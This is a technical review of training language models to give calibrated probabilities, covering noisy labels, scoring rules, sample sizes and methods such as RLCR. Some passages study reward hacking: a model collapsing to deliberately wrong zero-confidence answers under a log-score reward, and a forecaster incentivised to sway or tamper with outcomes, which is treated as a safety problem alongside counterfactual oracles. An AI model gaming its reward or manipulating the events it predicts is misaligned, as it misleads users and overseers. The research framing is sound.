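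Spending 13 minutes checking each question is easier to justify for an answer key, which researchers can correct and reuse, than for an outcome dataset, which soon becomes too old for new models. But corrections do not always reach the people who use the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that makers of new benchmarks copy labels from old ones, including the errors. Of the questions their method flagged, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions a revision of Humanity's Last Exam that separates questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A developer could leave the uncertain ones out of training, just as a forecasting site annuls a question.

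### What wrong labels do to confidence

Suppose an event has true probability p, and the resolver records the opposite of what happened in a share e of cases. The record shows "yes" if the event happened and the resolver got it right, or if it did not happen and the resolver got it wrong:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting the probability of the recorded label, which can differ from the probability of the event when labels contain errors. If 3% of labels are wrong, the best report for an event with a true probability of 99% is about 96%.

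| True probability | Best report, 1% errors | Best report, 3% errors | Best report, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 94.1% |

The same formula applies to answer keys if p is the probability that the model's answer is right and e is the probability that the key marks it incorrectly. In both cases, label errors barely change forecasts near 50% and distort forecasts most when the model should be nearly certain. A model trained on labels with a 3% error rate learns never to give a probability above 97%, and it will seem calibrated to a developer who tests it on similar labels.

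When some labels are wrong, the choice of score affects how strongly training pushes the model away from accurate forecasts near 100%. Suppose events have a true probability of 99% and 3% of labels are wrong. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0387 if the model reports 99% and 0.0378 if it reports 96%. The average log scores, where higher is better, are −0.191 and −0.166, a much larger difference. The log score has advantages for calibration, but it makes a few wrong labels more influential.

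Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for a forecaster who knows every event's true probability. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecaster can get a better average log score by keeping forecasts within certain limits. The best limits are 2e/(1 + 2e) and one minus that value, or 5.7% and 94.3% when e is 3%. The average gain is only about 0.002, because few events in this example are close to certain. It would be larger in a dataset full of unlikely events.

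Real errors may not be equally common in both directions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for imperfect human checkers, which also works for resolvers. If the resolver correctly records a share s of the events that happened, and wrongly records "yes" for a share a of those that did not, the best report is:

sp + a(1 − p)

Suppose a resolver never invents an event but misses 10% of those that happened, perhaps because few outlets reported them. Events with a true probability of 70% will be recorded as happening 63% of the time. Likewise, 99% becomes 89%, and 10% becomes 9%. Every probability falls, instead of moving towards 50%. Something similar happens when a model states its confidence in its own short answer. Mistakes in the answer key usually cause right answers to be marked wrong and almost never the reverse, so they mainly lower the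 model's confidence.

A developer who knows the error rates can reverse the formula. In this example, dividing 63% by 0.9 recovers the original 70%. But at high confidence, where the correction matters most, it is sensitive to the estimated error rate. If the error rate is the same in both directions and lies between 1.6% and 4%, a trained model's 96% could correspond to any true probability from 97.5% to 100%. Checking 100 labels by hand is not enough to narrow this range.

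A model that could tell which labels are likely to be wrong could lower its confidence on only those questions, but one that can't has to lower it on all of them. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such labels are hard to identify in advance on Polymarket. They gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from conflicting reports and other later developments, not from visibly poor wording.

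Some errors follow a pattern that a model can learn in training. If a resolver records "no" whenever it finds no news, the model learns to predict that obscure events will not happen. If an answer key repeats a popular misconception, the model learns to state it confidently. A model can learn a resolver's systematic errors from the labels even though, as Turtel and colleagues correctly note, it cannot influence a resolver that never sees its forecasts.

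### When the forecast changes the outcome

The case for using real outcomes as labels also depends on the model being unable to affect them. It can affect them if people read its forecasts and act on them. A published warning that a bank will collapse may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a forecast that a candidate cannot win may discourage donors.

Suppose a published forecast q makes an event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Only one forecast then matches the probability that it produces, which is 50%. The expected Brier score is:

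(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q)

| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

In this case, the forecast affects the outcome, and the only accurate forecast gets the worst score. The model scores best by announcing 0% or 100%. Either forecast is 10 percentage points from the event's actual probability, but it makes the outcome easier to predict. A proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest report scores best on average only when the report doesn't change the event's probability.

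*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback. It distinguishes a stable model, which is the best one for the data that its own predictions produce, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error once each model's influence on the data is included. In the example, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal. The paper shows that repeated retraining on new data converges to a stable model if the influence is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. A developer in the example who started by publishing 90% would see the event happen 82% of the time, publish 82%, then see it happen 75.6% of the time, and so on towards 50%.

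Whether live training would reward a model for influencing outcomes depends on the update method. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group share one outcome. Suppose the developer publishes their average forecast, 70%, and the event then has a 66% chance of happening. Rollouts slightly below 70% do better on average than those slightly above, so training moves the forecasts down towards 50%. Comparing rollouts within the group doesn't account for how a bolder published forecast would have changed the outcome for all of them. If the developer instead publishes one forecast per question and compares its reward with a learned estimate of the usual reward, forecasts near 0% or 100% get more reward than expected, so training pushes the model towards them.

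Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a "counterfactual oracle", set out with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), removes the incentive to influence people. A random device occasionally prevents anyone from reading the system's prediction, and the system is rewarded only in those cases, so its reward never depends on a prediction that someone has read.

Rewarding only the hidden forecasts has two drawbacks. If the device hides 5% of forecasts, a batch of 500 questions produces only 25 rewards. The system also learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose an event would then have a 30% chance, and the forecast's influence is the same as before. The system forecasts 30%, people read it, and the probability becomes 34%. During training, a developer could avoid losing data by keeping all forecasts private until their questions resolve.

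*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best-scoring forecast is generally inaccurate when forecasts affect outcomes. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. No scoring rule can guarantee this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

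Even for yes-or-no questions, such a rule can be impractical for training. In the example, one proper score weights errors at probability q in proportion to e^(20q). The best report is then 70%, which gives the event a 66% chance, so the forecast is only 4 points off. But this score gives an error near 90% about nine million times the weight of one near 10%, so a model trained with it would learn almost nothing about unlikely events.

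Reddy and Karmakar warn that their own proposal carries the same danger, because a system rewarded for predicting reality could learn to make reality more predictable. They call this an unsolved safety problem. The system might also tamper with the measurements or choose to forecast only easy questions.

Offline training doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because the outcomes have already happened. If a model in training now forecasts an election from last spring, nothing it writes can change a vote. The model can't influence answers fixed by researchers either. But after release, a widely read model may affect the events it forecasts, and offline training has not taught it to account for that effect. If its developer later trains a successor on those events, the successor can't change the outcomes, but the labels will partly reflect how people reacted to the older model's forecasts.

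## How much can one outcome teach about a probability?

Even a correctly recorded outcome is weak evidence of how confident a forecaster should have been. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has either a 60% or a 70% chance, and considers the two figures equally plausible. If the event happens, the probability that 70% is correct rises only from 50% to 54%. If it doesn't happen, that probability falls to 43%.

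Rewards based on single outcomes are just as uninformative. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and one rollout forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecast leads by 0.07. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the worse forecast leads by 0.13. The better forecast's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large. In three cases out of ten, the update favours the worse forecast. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* adds that the correct probability never earns the maximum reward, which always goes to a forecast of 0% or 100%.

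### How many questions it takes

A common standard is to trust a lead only if it is at least two standard errors. With n independent questions, the standard error is 0.092/√n, so an average lead of 0.01 meets this standard at about 340 questions. The 60% forecast scores better only if the event happens less than 65% of the time, and with 340 questions, 65% is two standard errors below the expected 70%.

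More generally, if the true chance is q and the worse forecast is off by d, the number of questions needed is 16q(1 − q)/d², so halving d quadruples the number.

| True chance | Worse forecast | Average Brier lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 336 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.0004 | 8,400 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 1,584 |

Even with this many questions, the measured lead would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Real comparisons are noisier. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues found that a lead of 0.011 over OpenAI's o1 was statistically significant but a lead of 0.010 was not. That implies a standard deviation of around 0.2 per question, probably because two models' forecasts often differ by much more than 10 points. Establishing a lead of 0.01 then takes about 1,600 questions.

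A training run with thousands of questions can therefore correct an error that affects all of them, such as probabilities that are generally too high. But a mistake about how often central banks surprise investors might affect only 30 questions, too few to correct a 10-point error. This may be one reason that reducing general bias made up more than half of the gain under every scoring rule in the comparison described earlier.

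### Facts are just as noisy, up to a point

A well-calibrated model gets about 70% of quiz questions right when it answers them with 70% confidence. A developer needs 336 of these answers to tell whether 70% or 60% is the better figure. Although the answer key settles each question, the developer learns no more about calibration from one answer than from one election.

The difference is how much of the uncertainty more knowledge could remove. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic and the rest aleatoric. In the thesis's example, someone can find out how many sides a die has, but not which side a fair roll will land on. A model that is 70% sure of a treaty's date can rightly become 99% sure after learning more history, which lowers its expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.01. But if all the evidence available today puts a bill's chance of passing at 70%, no honest forecast can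 have an expected score below 0.21. A model that scores much lower than this over many such bills has probably seen the outcomes.

Rising confidence can therefore be a sign of learning on factual questions, but on future events it is justified only up to a limit that nobody knows exactly. The best score anyone has achieved gives a rough bound. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on Turtel and colleagues' test, so the irreducible part of the score was probably no higher than that, but it could have been much lower.

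A single outcome also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. The right forecast for heads on the first toss is 50% for both coins, and either coin could produce either result. A second toss of the same coin would help tell them apart, but most world events happen only once.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator that turns a model's forecast into a range of possible probabilities. The average of the range is the corrected forecast, and the width shows how unsure the calibrator is of it. When the calibrator learns only from yes-or-no outcomes, its training objective reduces to the ordinary log score, which depends only on the average, so the calibrator learns nothing about the width. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, the calibrator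 also learns from crowd forecasts, which can supply some information about the width.

### Training on probabilities instead of outcomes

The thesis tested how much the noise matters by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version earned more reward the closer its answer was to the correct number. For the second, a program treated the correct number as a probability, so a correct answer of 70 became a label of 100 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise. The third earned a reward only for using the right format.

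After 512 examples, the model trained on correct numbers got about 75% of the problems right, and the format-only model got 67.5%. The models trained on random draws averaged about 65%, so the noisy labels were usually worse than no labels.

Noise may not be the only problem. According to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, these experiments used standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, and this weakens the results based on outcomes. On a problem whose answer is 70, the division pushes the model towards 100, so it could lower accuracy even with unlimited data.

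In another experiment, the thesis used resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which the thesis attributes to noise. But they didn't even learn to give a constant forecast near Metaculus' usual share of "yes" outcomes, which would probably have scored better. The division probably isn't the cause here, because it drives forecasts to extremes.

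Training went better with current market prices as labels. After training on 512 of Polymarket's busiest markets, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. Because the test measured agreement with prices, it shows that prices are easy to learn from but doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance (the noise of single outcomes) and bias (traders' errors).

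### Past win rates in American football

Researchers can get smoother labels from sport without relying on traders. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at any point in a National Football League (NFL) game, the probability that the team with the ball would win.

Rewarding the model with the Brier score against each game's actual result made its calibration worse. Singh and colleagues give two reasons. A single result is a noisy target, so the updates pulled the model towards whichever team had happened to win. The updates also damaged its reasoning by reinforcing bad arguments that came before a probability that happened to score well, and the model's explanations became incoherent.

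To remove the noise, they replaced the result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position. If 70% of teams that led by three points with five minutes left went on to win, the label for such a play is 0.7, whoever wins the game. The squared error of a 70% forecast is then always 0.01 lower than that of a 60% forecast, so even one play is enough to show which forecast is better.

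Two versions of the training protected the reasoning by not updating it. In one, the model gave its probability directly, without reasoning. In the other, it reasoned first, but a mask excluded the reasoning from the update, and the forecasts continued to follow from the arguments.

The version without reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than an untrained frontier model. However, the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator had the same Brier score as the trained model. The market had a slightly better score, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the others lacked.

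Tying with the table is a modest result, because the training labels were themselves past win rates. The method also needs situations that recur. Many teams have led by three points, but nobody can look up how often Ukraine's parliament has confirmed a particular candidate in particular circumstances. A developer could group loosely similar votes, but the rate would be noisy if the group were small and biased if the votes were poorly matched. Where the method works, its labels share features of both kinds of label, because the win rates come from real outcomes but researchers calculate them before training, much like an answer key.

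### Why raw outcomes worked elsewhere

Both Mantic and Turtel's team succeeded with raw outcomes. Their tasks, data and update methods all differed from those in the experiments that failed.

On broad question sets, a model can start with large errors that are easy to correct. In *Future-as-Label*, the untrained Qwen3-32B was off by more than 20 points on average. It takes about 80 outcomes to detect a 20-point error and more than 1,000 to detect a 5-point error. A model that already has a rough idea of who is winning a football game probably has mostly small errors left. Small errors could explain why progress was slow, but not why calibration got worse.

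Football data are also less plentiful than they look, because every play in a game shares one result. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) measured this effect by simulating a simplified game in which the ball moves one step left or right at random, so they could calculate the true win probability at every moment. They generated 4,101 games of 56 plays each, about as many plays as there are first downs in 16 years of real football, and fitted a standard machine-learning model.

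The model was only as accurate as one fitted to 56% as many plays whose results were independent. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. Using every play was still much better than using one play per game, because different plays cover different situations. But even with all 4,101 games, an interval for the win probability had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true value 90% of the time.

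Both successful teams also changed the update by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues also limited how far the model could drift in each round. They had seen damaged reasoning too, but used the penalties described earlier instead of a mask. Such penalties catch a sentence that switches language halfway through, but may miss a fluent argument that ends in a number that scores well by luck.

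Mantic reports in its post for Thinking Machines that batches of more than 64 questions tended to make training unstable. Larger batches should average out more of the noise from individual outcomes, so noise cannot have been the only problem.

*we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares learning from single outcomes to learning to predict the next word. A typo in the training text penalizes a model for a good prediction, but such errors average out, especially if the updates get smaller as training proceeds. The comparison is sound in principle, but forecasting has far less data. Even the small date-limited models described earlier learned from about 100 billion tokens, while Turtel and colleagues' larger dataset had 110,000 questions.

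### When one election settles many questions

The sample-size calculation assumed independent questions, but many events share a cause. Paleka and colleagues consider a model that must forecast 2025 US politics as of September 2024. Many answers, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments, depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages them, while a gambler picks one winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won.

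In their simplified version, a single hidden coin toss sets the chance of "yes" at either two-thirds for every question or one-third for every question. The table shows the expected log score per question, where higher is better.

| Forecast on every question | If the chance is two-thirds | If the chance is one-third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
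| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast of 50% has the best expected score averaged over both ways the hidden coin can land. But the coin lands only once, and whichever way it lands, one of the gamblers has the best expected score. With enough questions, that gambler almost certainly ranks first. It also looks perfectly calibrated, because about 67% of its 67% forecasts come true, while the honest forecaster appears to be off by 17 percentage points.

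Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps. Any two of them have a correlation of 1/9, so the average of n questions is as noisy as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)/9) independent ones. By this measure, 336 questions, or even a million, are equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones.

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest later described choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current language models are consistent enough to follow such a strategy, but a developer can produce the same result by accident. For example, if ten models have different political leanings and the developer keeps the one with the best score, the choice may depend mainly on who won the election.

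Training on a single period carries a similar risk. Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* used a period that included one US presidential election. On any question that depended on the election, the reward favoured reasoning that leaned towards the eventual winner, whether or not the evidence at the time supported it.

### Perfect calibration without any insight

Paleka and colleagues also show how little a good calibration score can mean. Imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and a separate question about each cardinal's chances. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. We can score both forecasters on the 100 questions:

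| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five favourites, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE; lower is better) | 0 | 0.010 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the cardinals. The second is more useful and has better Brier and log scores, but a worse ECE.

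The 10% forecasts may be exactly right. If one of five such favourites becomes pope in half of all conclaves, each has a 10% chance on average. But in any single conclave, the share of favourites who become pope is either 0% or 20%, so the forecasts always look wrong by 10 points. Only a series of conclaves could show that they were calibrated.

### Getting more from each outcome

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes much of the noise. If a developer tested the 60% and 70% forecasts on separate sets of questions, each set would need 1,680 questions to establish the same lead, instead of 336 shared ones. GRPO has this advantage because it compares a group of rollouts on the same question. But extra rollouts can't replace extra questions, because all the rollouts on a question are scored against the same outcome. The thesis reports that using 32 rollouts per question instead of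 16 made no significant difference.

New questions help most when they concern unrelated events. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods and reporting how much their scores vary, as investors do with returns. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to change, or a model that guessed the winner of the 2024 election could benefit from that guess in every test. Even separate periods may not be enough when an event like the Covid-19 pandemic affects almost every important question for years.

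Using several periods is hard with current models because only a few months of outcomes come after their training data ends. An older model gives researchers more periods, but the results may not apply to newer models.

Reporting discrimination alongside calibration would expose a forecaster who relies only on base rates, like the one who gave every cardinal 1%. Reporting scores separately for different kinds of question also helps. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% to every toss-up gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, although someone preparing for disasters would prefer the first.

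## Does confidence learned from forecasting carry over to other questions?

Most people who rely on a language model's confidence want to know things like whether a dose is safe, whether a calculation is right or when a treaty was signed, rather than how a future event will turn out. Training on forecasts helps them only if what the model learns carries over to those questions.

### OpenForecaster on ordinary tests

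Chandak and colleagues tested this with OpenForecaster, the version of Qwen3-8B they trained mainly on open-ended news questions. They ran it on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (expert-written science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), three tests with answers set by researchers. The model got no news articles, so it had to rely on memory and reasoning.

Calibration improved on all three tests, though the size of each improvement is shown only in a chart. A separate chart shows relative gains and losses in accuracy, but Chandak and colleagues claim transfer only for calibration. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that forecasting training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA.

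They suggest using this confidence to decide when a model should abstain. If the model gives its answer a probability below 10%, a program replaces the answer with "I do not know". The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability c gains on average by answering only if c is above k/(1 + k). The 10% threshold suits a user for whom a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 90%.

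The rule requires discrimination as well as calibration. If a model outputs 12% on every question, a 10% threshold lets every answer through and a 15% threshold blocks them all.

### Learning confidence from fixed answers

Damani and colleagues took the opposite approach with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It uses the reward described earlier, one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and then states its confidence.

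They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. They deleted both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed, much like a forecaster.

The log score would have been a dangerous choice here because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with honest confidence yields an average reward of −0.23 under a log penalty, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence yields 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In an artificial guessing task, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. On HotpotQA the log version did not collapse,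 but it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version. Forecasters of yes-or-no questions can use the log score safely because they cannot choose which event to forecast.

The table compares the untrained model with the RLCR model. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

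| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained task) | 39.7% → 62.1% | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.8% → 60.8% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% → 12.1% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 39.5% → 41.5% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.8% → 45.4% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% → 86.3% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
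| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% → 91.3% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.73 |

Calibration on the trained task became almost perfect. On the six unfamiliar tests, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.40 to 0.21, while ordinary training, which scores answers only as right or wrong, raised it to 0.46. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that 0.21 is still high.

One SimpleQA question was about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The untrained model gave a wrong name with 95% confidence, and the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model was also wrong, but its stated confidence was only 25%. A 50% confidence threshold would have replaced its answer with "I do not know", but a 10% threshold would have kept it.

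### Challenges and extensions

Damani and colleagues found that the calibration reward reduced accuracy only slightly. The RLCR model scored 62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% with right-or-wrong training. For versions trained and tested on mathematics, the corresponding scores were 72.7% and 72.9%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) disputes this, reporting that existing methods that train accuracy and calibration together cannot fix overconfidence without noticeably harming performance. The paper proposes DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately.

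Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler form of separation. They took a model already trained for accuracy and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for joint training. They suspect that this was partly due to the starting model, so whether separation helps remains unclear from this experiment.

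Another limit is that a model trained with reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values it produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model gives 95% confidence in every rollout, the update has no lower value to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

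*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. This suits questions with several plausible answers, such as a diagnosis or the next prime minister. On a medical dataset, the model covered more of the plausible diagnoses than a model trained to give a single answer and sampled three times, and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

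### Has anyone compared the two?

No study found so far has trained the same model both ways with the same amount of data and computing. The closest comparison is between OpenForecaster and RLCR, which Damani and colleagues also applied to OpenForecaster's starting model, Qwen3-8B. RLCR lowered that model's average ECE on unfamiliar tests from 0.28 to 0.17. But OpenForecaster's training made five passes over about 54,000 questions with eight rollouts each, or about 2.2 million in total, while the main RLCR run made one pass over 20,000 questions with 32 rollouts each, or 640,000. OpenForecaster also earned an extra point for a correct answer, so the rewards differed too.

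For a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of one model with the same reward, update method and number of rollouts. One copy would train on news questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the other on fixed-answer questions in the same format. The untrained model should be right equally often on both sets, because otherwise the copy with harder questions would learn lower confidence from being wrong more often. The researchers would also need to check both sets for incorrect labels.

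They would then test both copies on easy facts, hard facts and new forecasts, and report accuracy, ECE and discrimination for each. If the copy trained on outcomes were better calibrated on facts as well as forecasts, its training would have taught it something more general. If each copy did best on its own kind of question, developers should choose training questions that resemble the intended use. The tests would need many questions. If the per-question difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2, as in the earlier comparison with o1, a test using the 448 questions in the main GPQA set cannot reliably detect a lead smaller than about 0.02.

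### What might the model have learned?

A model that becomes better calibrated on unfamiliar tests may only have learned to state lower confidence, not to judge better which of its answers are correct. Lower confidence would improve calibration where the model had been overconfident, worsen it where the model had been well calibrated, and leave discrimination unchanged.

CommonsenseQA fits this prediction. The untrained model was almost perfectly calibrated on it, but apparently by luck, since its accuracy and ECE imply that its average stated confidence was between 89% and 96% on all six tests. After training, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because at 91% accuracy overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of it.

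The RLCR model was right on 44% of held-out questions like those it trained on. To calculate what lowering confidence alone could achieve, we can assume that the model kept its answers on the six unfamiliar tests but stated 44% confidence in every answer.

| Confidence | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 44% for every answer | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| RLCR model | 0.21 | 0.21 |

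The constant achieves more than four-fifths of the improvement in ECE and about three-quarters of the improvement in Brier score. But its AUROC is 0.5, whereas the trained model's AUROC rose on all six tests, from an average of 0.54 to 0.68. So the model learned more than caution from RLCR, although caution accounts for most of the better calibration. The model's confidence varied too little between tests. Assuming its errors in confidence on each test were mostly in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and 66% on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 86%.

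The same doubt applies to OpenForecaster. In a preliminary experiment, Chandak and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-8B answered only 19.3% of open-ended news questions correctly, so training on such questions rewards low confidence. The three tests they chose are all hard, and lowering confidence on every question could improve calibration on each test. An easy test on which the untrained model was already well calibrated, or AUROC for each benchmark, would help show whether training did more than lower confidence overall.

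A general drop in confidence cannot explain every improvement. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the untrained models were underconfident when they judged scientific evidence. Training with proper scoring rules moved their average probability close to the true rate of 50% and also improved discrimination. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration slightly but made discrimination worse.

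Learning the answer format could also look like transfer. If the untrained model often fails to state a usable number, or is never asked to consider what could be wrong, practice with the format should bring most of the gain, whatever the reward. Damani and colleagues' results are evidence against this. They asked again whenever a model gave no valid confidence, and they gave the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty as the RLCR model. With those instructions, its ECE on unfamiliar tests fell only from 0.46 to 0.39, still far above RLCR's 0.21. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.26.

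Format did affect accuracy in one run. A version of the model trained to imitate written analyses, then trained on mathematics, scored only 43.8% on unfamiliar tests. It often worked out the right answer but then put a random number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

If training improves a model's ability to judge whether its answers are correct, its confidence should rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, even in subjects it did not train on. The higher AUROC supports this, though the 0.55 on GPQA is barely above chance. Training may instead have only taught the model to express information about its correctness that it already had, since a model that states 95% for every answer gives no sign of which ones are more likely to be right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines the related question of whether,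 after calibration training, a model's internal activity still holds information about correctness that its stated confidence misses.

### Could a formula do the same job?

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards, without changing the model. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, with both numbers fitted to questions whose answers are known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's bot tournaments and related research, cites Phan and colleagues, whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 with this method. That is about a third of the 0.02 improvement that gpt-oss-120b got from training on outcomes, though the questions and systems differed.

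Such a formula cannot improve discrimination, and it may fail on a new kind of question. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of questions and applied them to another. On MMLU, the uncorrected Brier score was 0.233 (lower is better). A simple correction fitted on separate MMLU questions lowered it to 0.137, and one fitted on TriviaQA lowered it to 0.195. But one fitted on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, raised it to 0.439. A method that also used the model's written reasoning raised it only to 0.240 when fitted on PopQA.

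Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a stronger baseline, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03. On unfamiliar tests, its ECE was 0.24, against 0.21 for RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.68. RLCR's main advantage outside its training task was therefore that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. In forecasting, *CHAIN* (2026) likewise reports that corrections after the fact left more calibration error than its own method and sometimes reduced accuracy.

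### Distant, conditional and causal questions

Even within forecasting, skill declines as questions become less like the usual ones. When Chandak and colleagues split their test by month, accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025. OpenForecaster stayed ahead of the untrained model throughout, but a four-month test provides little evidence about how it would do on a question about 2050.

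For questions that resolve by 2028, the paper could check only logical consistency. In its detailed results, training reduced violations by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but the main text gives 44% and 19%. On the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, violations rose by 46% and 37%. A direct test of long-range calibration would need a model whose training text ended many years ago. A researcher could train a model with a 2013 cutoff on outcomes from 2014, then score its forecasts for 2024, but the date-limited models described earlier may be too weak for this.

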